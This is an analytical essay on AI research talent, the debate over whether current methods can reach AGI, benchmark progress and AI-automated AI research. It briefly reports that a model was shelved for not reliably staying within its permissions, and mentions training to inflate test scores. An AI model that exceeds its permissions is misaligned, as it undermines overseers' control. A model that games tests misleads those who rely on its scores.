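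The case for concentration therefore depends on whether star researchers help each other more than they help ordinary researchers. Moretti made a similar assumption when he estimated how much innovation the United States would lose if its clusters were all the same size. Wiebe found that patenting rises more steeply with size in large clusters than Moretti had reported, which would make the loss about three times as large. Adjusting for patent quality brought the estimated loss back to around the original figure. If cluster size doesn't cause the extra patents, there may be no loss.

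Even if Moretti's elasticity were causal and applied to companies, poaching researchers would hardly change the companies' total output. Merging two laboratories of 1,000 equally good researchers would raise their combined output by 4.8%. Moving 50 researchers from one to the other would raise it by about 0.01%, because the shrinking laboratory would lose almost as much output as the growing one gained.

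A better argument for concentration is that the date of AGI depends on the fastest laboratory, not on the field's total output. Two equal laboratories that keep secrets from each other probably repeat much of each other's work. If they merged, the combined laboratory would be faster than either had been, even with diminishing returns from adding researchers. This is a good reason to expect a merger of the leaders, or a national project that absorbed them, to bring AGI sooner. The argument does not apply when a company that is behind hires from the leaders, as Meta did in 2025. That takes researchers away from the laboratories most likely to build AGI first and may delay it slightly.

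Moves can still help by spreading knowledge. A recruit can tell her new colleagues which experiments failed, and her former colleagues will still know it too. The 4% gain that Murata and Nakajima found among inventors with no direct link to the newcomer suggests that such benefits can spread beyond her employer. But secrecy at the new company would limit these benefits, and rivals may respond to poaching by telling their own staff less.

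High pay may bring more people into AI. A physics student who reads about nine-figure offers might choose machine learning and so add to the field's research labour, which poaching does not do. But she would need years of training and perhaps a good supervisor. If companies also hire the best professors, they gain experienced researchers now but weaken the training of future ones. The results for German PhD students suggest that this weaker training could harm the field more than the loss of the professors' own papers.

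### The cost of pursuing one approach

Gathering researchers can also reduce the number of approaches tried, because people who share managers, compute and a deadline have to agree on what to build. Suppose ten teams try ten different approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten teams instead join the most popular approach and raise its chance from 10% to 30%, the field's chance of success falls from 65% to 30%.

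James Evans, one of the three researchers behind the study of team size, gives funders similar advice. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he says they should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and pay for many small, largely disconnected efforts. This variety can preserve useful but unpopular methods, such as neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on them through years when most AI researchers preferred other methods, and the field might have lost them if everyone had pursued the most popular approach.

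The calculation changes if one approach is already much more promising than the rest. Such an approach might have a 70% chance of success with one team and 90% with all ten. Keeping one team on it and spreading the other nine over separate long shots gives about an 88% chance that at least one approach succeeds, which is nearly as good as putting everyone on the favorite. Someone confident that scaling large language models will lead to AGI can therefore reasonably accept less variety.

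Splitting researchers into many teams is harder than these figures imply, because the teams must also split the compute. A team with a tenth of the chips may have no real chance of success if its idea works only at large scale. The transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, was much smaller in small models. Still, researchers can test many ideas with little compute before anyone commits a data centre to them. Three people at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks in 2012. OpenAI later credited hundreds of people for GPT-4, and a company that gathers famous researchers into one group to train one model is also building a large team. The sociologist Jason Owen-Smith told The Scientist that science needs small teams for risky projects and large ones to develop the ideas that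 work.

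## Can current methods reach AGI, or are new ideas needed?

Whether a field should put most of its best people on one approach depends on how likely that approach is to work. Most of the leading laboratories have bet on LLMs. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of system to build on. Ilya Sutskever thinks that making today's systems bigger will keep improving them but leave an important gap between them and people. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argues with five colleagues that nobody can build a human-like mind by training a machine on data in any realistic amount of time. This argument would also rule out what LeCun and Sutskever are trying to build.

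### LeCun and world models

An LLM learns mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. LeCun argues that people never write down most of what they know about the physical world. In talks he compares an LLM with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her eyes have sent her brain about 10¹⁴ bytes, at roughly two megabytes a second. A large LLM trains on a similar amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But the child has learned how objects behave when pushed or dropped, which LeCun thinks text alone can't teach properly.

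He thinks training a model to predict video pixel by pixel wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a model trained to do so would waste most of its capacity. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a system that compresses its input into a short description without the unpredictable details, then learns to predict how that description will change after an action. This predictor is called a world model. To move a cup, the system would use its world model to predict the results of several possible movements, then choose the one that ends closest to its goal.

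Meta tested part of this idea before LeCun left. It trained its V-JEPA 2 model (2025) on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Robots using the model could pick up unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms and put them down elsewhere, with success rates of 65% to 80%. That's impressive for so little robot training, though a long way from AGI. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs (for Advanced Machine Intelligence), raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models further. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy quoted him calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

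Some of LeCun's more specific claims have held up poorly. In a January 2022 podcast with Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could explain this. LeCun has also argued that errors build up as an LLM writes. If each step has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, a 100-step answer is right only 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer almost never is. But this assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes, and reasoning models often do.

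Some networks also form a partial world model without anyone designing them to. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the board's state from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the model's moves changed to match. An Othello board is a much simpler world than a kitchen, so this doesn't refute LeCun. But it does favor a weaker version of his claim, that the world models inside LLMs are too patchy or take too many resources to learn, which is harder to test than the claim that LLMs have none.

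### Sutskever and learning like a person

Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* gives the fullest account of Sutskever's view. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried all sorts of things, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because they knew that more data and compute would give them a better model, whereas researchers sent to discover something might find nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. So he thinks the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

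Many people took this to mean that progress was about to stall. He later clarified that scaling will continue to bring improvements but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This is quite a change from 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist and an interview with Patel had a section titled "New ideas are overrated".

Sutskever thinks today's models lack the ability to generalise, which means applying what one has learned to cases that differ from the examples. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks today's models are like the first student, but even more so, because companies collect every programming problem they can find and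 generate more.

Poor generalisation might explain why models do so well on tests and still make odd mistakes in ordinary work. In Sutskever's example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces another. When the user points this out, it brings back the first. He suspects that researchers unintentionally make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests, because they want good scores on release day. If a model generalises poorly, this training improves its test scores much more than its other work.

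Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than machines do, and that machines could have one too. His evidence is that people learn mathematics and programming from few examples, though these skills are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. He accepts that evolution does explain quick learning in vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because she has been able to recognise cars since she was small. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the human method harder to copy. He has ideas about how this method works but wouldn't describe them, saying only that people in his field don't discuss every idea freely, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

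Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI work, agrees with much of this but expects LLMs to remain part of the eventual solution. He told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He pointed out that models don't get better at a job by doing it, as a human colleague does, because they start each session without what they learned in the last. He also complained that reinforcement learning is wasteful, because a single score at the end of a long, successful attempt reinforces every step, including the mistakes.

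Sutskever expects a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends, to help with this. For example, a chess player who has just lost a piece for nothing can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. He thinks value functions would make training more efficient, but that current methods could reach the same results more slowly without them, so he doesn't think they are the missing idea.

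Richard Sutton takes a more radical position and wouldn't start from an LLM at all. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and people who favour scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. It argued that general methods that use more and more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. But he thinks LLMs also depend on human knowledge, because they learn to imitate what people have written. He wants a system that has goals, acts in the world, and learns throughout its life from what happens next.

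François Chollet mainly wants AI to learn from few examples, which is how he defines intelligence. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a handful of examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, also wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, but mainly to make AI more reliable. He thinks neural networks will keep failing unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, however much data they get.

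### The argument that learning a human-like mind is intractable

None of these critics thinks AGI is impossible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further and offer a mathematical proof that building AGI from data is infeasible. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and can draw error-free examples of situations and how people behave in them. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. Dr. Ingenia's task is to find such a program no longer than K, the storage space she has.

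Her program, A, doesn't have to be very good. With reasonable luck in the examples, it has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description in bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to beat 1% by the small margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

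Even so, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable, which means that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, for example, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must work out which of two cases holds. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, given a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

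Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. A solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, a perfect program probably doesn't exist. Her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

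They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will almost certainly be nothing like a human mind. They consider today's systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people don't test them hard enough. Building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, they argue, because anyone who could quickly build the pieces and put them together would have solved the original problem.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails because it requires a method that can learn any pattern a fast process can generate. The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any such pattern, even one unrelated to people. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that can learn human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Her method could work well on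 people but fail on the output of a cipher, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks computers can already learn. If "photographs" and "labels" replace "situations" and "behaviours", the mathematics stays the same, and the conclusion is that no computer can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. AlexNet learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

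To repair the argument, someone would have to show that human behaviour contains patterns as hard as those in the puzzle. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including some whose results look random to anyone who sees only the answer. Guerzhoy replies that the intermediate steps on the paper are also human behaviour, and that learning may be much easier with those steps in the data. Leaving them out would make the problem artificial, like asking a machine to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it never sees. Most procedures people carry out also resemble ones for which someone has already written code.

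A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. AlexNet's design suited natural images, for example, and a child's brain presumably suits human behaviour. Nobody knows whether engineers can find a suitable bias for AGI, but no proof rules it out. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't shown that AGI by learning is possible either.

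Even a valid proof of this kind might not matter much in practice, because it would show how difficulty grows as situations become more complex without showing how complex they must be before the problem becomes infeasible. Companies routinely use software to solve large cases of SAT, a logic problem that is intractable in general, because the cases that arise in practice have structure that makes them easier to solve. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) lists checking hardware designs among the uses of such software. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle and still infeasible, and that nobody should call AGI inevitable just because the brain computes, but their theorem doesn't show that AGI is infeasible.

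### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

Critics of LLMs often quote a statistic from the same AAAI publication, for which a panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by Francesca Rossi, wrote about 17 topics in AI and surveyed the wider community. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The results use the phrase "scaling up current AI approaches", so the question covered more than LLMs.

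The survey had 475 respondents, 53% of them in North America. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most had therefore probably never helped train one of the largest models, which could make them less informed about what scaling can do, or less biased in its favour.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, but TechSpot presented the 76% as a share of all 475 researchers. According to AAAI, 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose AI with a physical body, and 36% answered the questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger opinions about AGI than those who skipped the topic.

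The wording also groups together people who thought LLMs needed one modest addition and people who thought LLMs had nothing to do with intelligence, since both could choose "unlikely". When AAAI published the results in March 2025, reasoning models had been available for only about six months, and the panel described work on them as research into the weaknesses of LLMs. Some respondents may have therefore considered reasoning training a new idea rather than one of the "current approaches".

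Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, relying heavily on explicit rules and logic. This is close to Marcus's view. The panel itself pointed to current systems' weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, and understanding of cause and effect.

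### How the models have done since

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for systems that rely on memorised patterns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models in 2024, solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, though he didn't think o3 was AGI. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, much less than o3 had cost.

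ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Many of its puzzles require combining several rules or applying a rule differently depending on the context. The leading reasoning models at first scored in the low single digits, and models without reasoning training scored about zero. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so players have to learn the controls and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person. The formula squares that ratio, so a system that needs ten times as many actions gets only 1% for that level. This partly explains why the best model scored just 0.5% at first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%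 in July.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same day in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines, among other things, what the model can still see of its earlier moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing a long record of events.

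ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, so the 99.9% score doesn't represent a jump from it. The 99.9% is still informative, because there is little reason to exclude memory software when testing whether a complete system built around an LLM can master an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score makes Astra AGI.

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is meant to challenge research mathematicians. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in June 2026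 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and had cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can hardly account for a rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

These results contradict several predictions. Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, but whatever limits deep learning has, it didn't reach them then. LLM-based systems have also solved puzzles unlike their training data and done research-level mathematics, which some people thought they never could.

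This evidence does less to weaken Sutskever's objection, because he already expected high test scores and doubts that they carry over to other work. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They warn that test material can leak into training data and that companies train their models to do well on popular tests. ARC Prize and Epoch AI keep many of their problems private, which helps, but a company can still practise on similar ones. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 probably rose so fast both because models became better at learning and because laboratories quickly learned to train for this type of game.

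### What counts as a current method

When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, the standard method was to train a transformer to predict text and then adjust it with examples and human ratings. Laboratories have since added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and have given models time to reason before answering, tools for searching and running code, and files for keeping notes. Marcus argued in 2025 that models that write and run code are a version of the hybrid he had long recommended. A supporter of scaling can reply that the core is still a transformer that improves with more compute.

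Both sides have a point, but each can easily define "new idea" in a way that makes it right. Critics can count every addition that works as a new idea and conclude that scaling wasn't enough, while their opponents can call each addition a "current method" as soon as it works and conclude that current methods are enough. Sutskever recognised this problem when Patel asked what companies would scale next. He said that with a whole new way of training, it becomes unclear whether a company is scaling or just using its resources better.

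The answer depends on what "current methods" means. If it means predicting text with ever larger models, the critics were probably right, since the large gains on the ARC-AGI puzzles came with reasoning training. If it means large neural networks that learn from prediction and reward, with software around them for tools and memory, progress since 2024 supports continuing with them. The additions came within a few years, mostly from the laboratories already building LLMs, and nobody had to discard the networks or the data centres. Supporters of current methods can reasonably expect that a few more additions of the same size will solve the remaining problems.

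Reliability is one of the remaining weaknesses. The longest tasks a model can complete half the time are several times as long as the longest it can complete 80% of the time, and many employers would want a success rate much higher than 80%. Errors matter more when a system acts without supervision. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

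Continual learning is harder to assess. Deployed models generally don't update their parameters between conversations, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage. But a system can write notes and read them later, and the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that good record-keeping can make up for a lot of this limitation. It's unclear whether it can make up for all of it. After six months in a job, an engineer has a feel for which parts of the code tend to break, and she probably couldn't write down everything she knows for her replacement. If notes are enough for most jobs, then Sutskever, Karpathy and Sutton are right that models differ from people in this way, but the difference matters less than they think.

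There is little evidence on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and stronger models have come out since, but the contrast with mathematics is what Sutskever would expect. A mathematical problem usually comes with a precise question and a way to check the answer, so it suits reinforcement learning. A researcher also has to decide which question is worth asking and whether messy results support the conclusion, and nobody has a quick, reliable way to score those judgments.

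### What each view implies for gathering talent

If LeCun is right, a company that hires the best LLM researchers is improving a technology that won't lead to AGI. Talent would still matter a great deal, but the most useful people might be working on robotics or computer vision, some of them at universities or small companies that the 2025 hiring campaigns ignored. The best response would be to fund several alternatives to LLMs, because Sutton, who also rejects LLMs, has a different plan from LeCun's.

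Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the industry with more companies than ideas. Talent matters most if he is right and ideas are the bottleneck, because one person with the right idea could be worth more than a data centre. But since nobody knows where that idea will come from, this is a reason to spread able people over different approaches rather than put them all on the same model.

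It's less clear how much compute those people would need. Sutskever pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he thinks are equivalent to about two of today's. Patel replied that researchers came to believe in the transformer only as it kept working at larger and larger scale, and asked how Safe Superintelligence would recognise the next transformer among 50 ideas. He added that, by public estimates, OpenAI spends more on experiments each year than Safe Superintelligence has raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger companies split their research compute among many projects and product features, and that his company has enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach is right.

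Patel's worry seems justified, given how much the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale. A company with plenty of chips could let small groups explore ideas and then scale up the best ones, if its managers were willing to support work that might make their main model obsolete. But the secrecy Sutskever described is a problem, because an idea that stays inside a small company may never be tested at full scale.

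If current methods can reach AGI with only more compute and some engineering, elite researchers still help, but mainly by saving time and avoiding wasted training runs. A laboratory would then do better to concentrate them on work with its largest computers, as Meta has done, than to spread them across speculative projects.

If van Rooij and colleagues were right, hiring top researchers wouldn't help companies reach AGI at all. Their theorem allows Dr. Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, to use any learning method anyone could devise, so neither a more brilliant engineer nor a thousand times the compute would succeed. Companies might still make money from the systems the paper calls decoys. But the proof doesn't establish that human behaviour is among the patterns machines can't learn, so it gives companies little reason to change whom they hire.

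## What changes when AI systems do the research?

For most of AI's history, only people have done the research. A laboratory that wanted more researchers had to wait years for new ones to train or hire them from another employer. AI systems that can do research would loosen this limit, because a laboratory that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow, without taking researchers from rivals. Doubling the compute doubles the number of copies.

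Cunningham and colleagues write this AI labour as

N = K · C^γ

N is the effective number of AI researchers, K is the compute used to run them, and C is the model's capability. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much a better model helps compared with running more copies. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Older estimates of γ imply that one extra ECI point helps about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. That range is rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and models.

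Copies of an AI system that does research take up chips that could serve customers or run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Copies of one model may also tend to produce the same ideas, in which case returns would diminish faster from adding copies than from adding people.

### When the loop sustains itself

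More capable models speed up research into better algorithms, which produce still more capable models. The main question is whether this loop could keep accelerating progress if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. The loop's existence doesn't show that it could, because most technologies help a little with their own improvement, as when engineers use computers to design chips.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles from 1 to 2 in a year. The next doubling, from 2 to 4, is twice as big a step, so it would take two years at the same research speed. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, the second doubling takes 16 months and the third takes 21, so progress slows. If each doubling makes research 2.5 times as fast, the second takes under ten months and the third under eight. For every doubling to take a year, research has to become twice as fast each time A doubles.

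Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop amounts to

φ + a · b > 1

φ is the exponent on existing knowledge in the idea production function. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models b% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability makes research a% faster. φ seems to be below 1, so progress accelerates only if AI's contribution, a · b, exceeds 1 − φ. If φ were 0.6, a · b would have to exceed 0.4.

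In the example where research gets 2.5 times faster with each doubling, the doublings take at most five years in total, however many there are. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. A real laboratory would run out of something first, but even a few such doublings would be a very big change.

Even if AI did all of the research, progress could still slow down if each improvement were hard enough to find. So the condition above doesn't imply I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The loop could also sustain itself while people still did some of the work.

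People inside the laboratories take the possibility seriously. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also called that month for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

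### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort.

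Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point, which is too little. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, though they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

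This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One estimate they list, which covers all stages of training, has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year. With that figure, their formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so the loop passes at 9%. But in a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, technical workers put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only about 4% a point, so the loop fails even at the 7% threshold.

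A loop that passes the test at first can later fail it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

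Another feedback loop doesn't require AI to do any research. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better models. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, citing the company's filing for a share sale, that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Its headcount grew a little more than fivefold over nearly the same period.

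### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and development work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the model "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

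None of the work was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as the level where a system identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check the 26% figure.

If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster, not 26%. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, because somebody has to check what the model did.

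OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

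The intern still needs a good deal of supervision. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and those tasks are well short of "a few days". An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, but only where it found a clear outcome. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that the 3.1 figure measures work handed to agents, not the number of researchers replaced.

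According to Anthropic's filing, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September. Since April, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, has exceeded its monthly personnel costs. Those costs exclude pay in shares, a large part of researchers' pay at AI companies, and Claude's list price is presumably well above what it costs Anthropic to run.

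### Whether better models arrive sooner

These figures measure activity, which can rise much faster than progress. In its own assessment for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased results, training and compute data, and staff. It found, in results published in November, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

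The two findings are fairly close, since 1.9 is just short of a doubling and the interval extends well above 2. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and found that growth in compute didn't explain it. If that is right, AI alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, which is a large effect but far smaller than a 45-fold increase in code.

The estimate relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

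METR's result doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because AI can double the pace of research once without starting a loop that keeps accelerating by itself. To show that the loop sustains itself, the pace would have to keep rising after the growth in people and chips had stopped, and both are still growing. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A gain that large over 16 ECI points would pass Cunningham and colleagues' test, but these were the highest answers in a Slack poll, and the newer model presumably scores more than 16 points above the old one.

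### Choosing problems and judging results

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The best evidence on what happens when agents work alone comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and rented chips. The original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 on a scale like the one used for conference submissions.

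One agent had to study how to control the personas a language model can take on. It planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a detector for changes in the kind of data a model receives. It tried and rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second agent's paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

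AI reviewers had already found many of the faults that the human reviewers pointed out. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review tool never recommended accepting a paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better AI researchers through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether this one was reliable, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

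Beforehand, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections weren't a great surprise. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed nearly all their errors. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model showed most of the same weaknesses, though it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

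The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they acknowledge. A more serious problem is that laboratories may not need this kind of research to improve their models. Agents have beaten human experts at training small models efficiently and at other tasks with a clear score, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of frontier development is made up of such tasks.

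AI judgement may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compares how well Claude and human researchers make decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than noticing that the whole project should be abandoned, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to do.

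### Attention and compute

For now, the people who direct the agents are a bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal study that Anthropic published in October 2026. By August, agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, but the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI systems took up 22% of interactive sessions in the spring, up from 10% the previous autumn.

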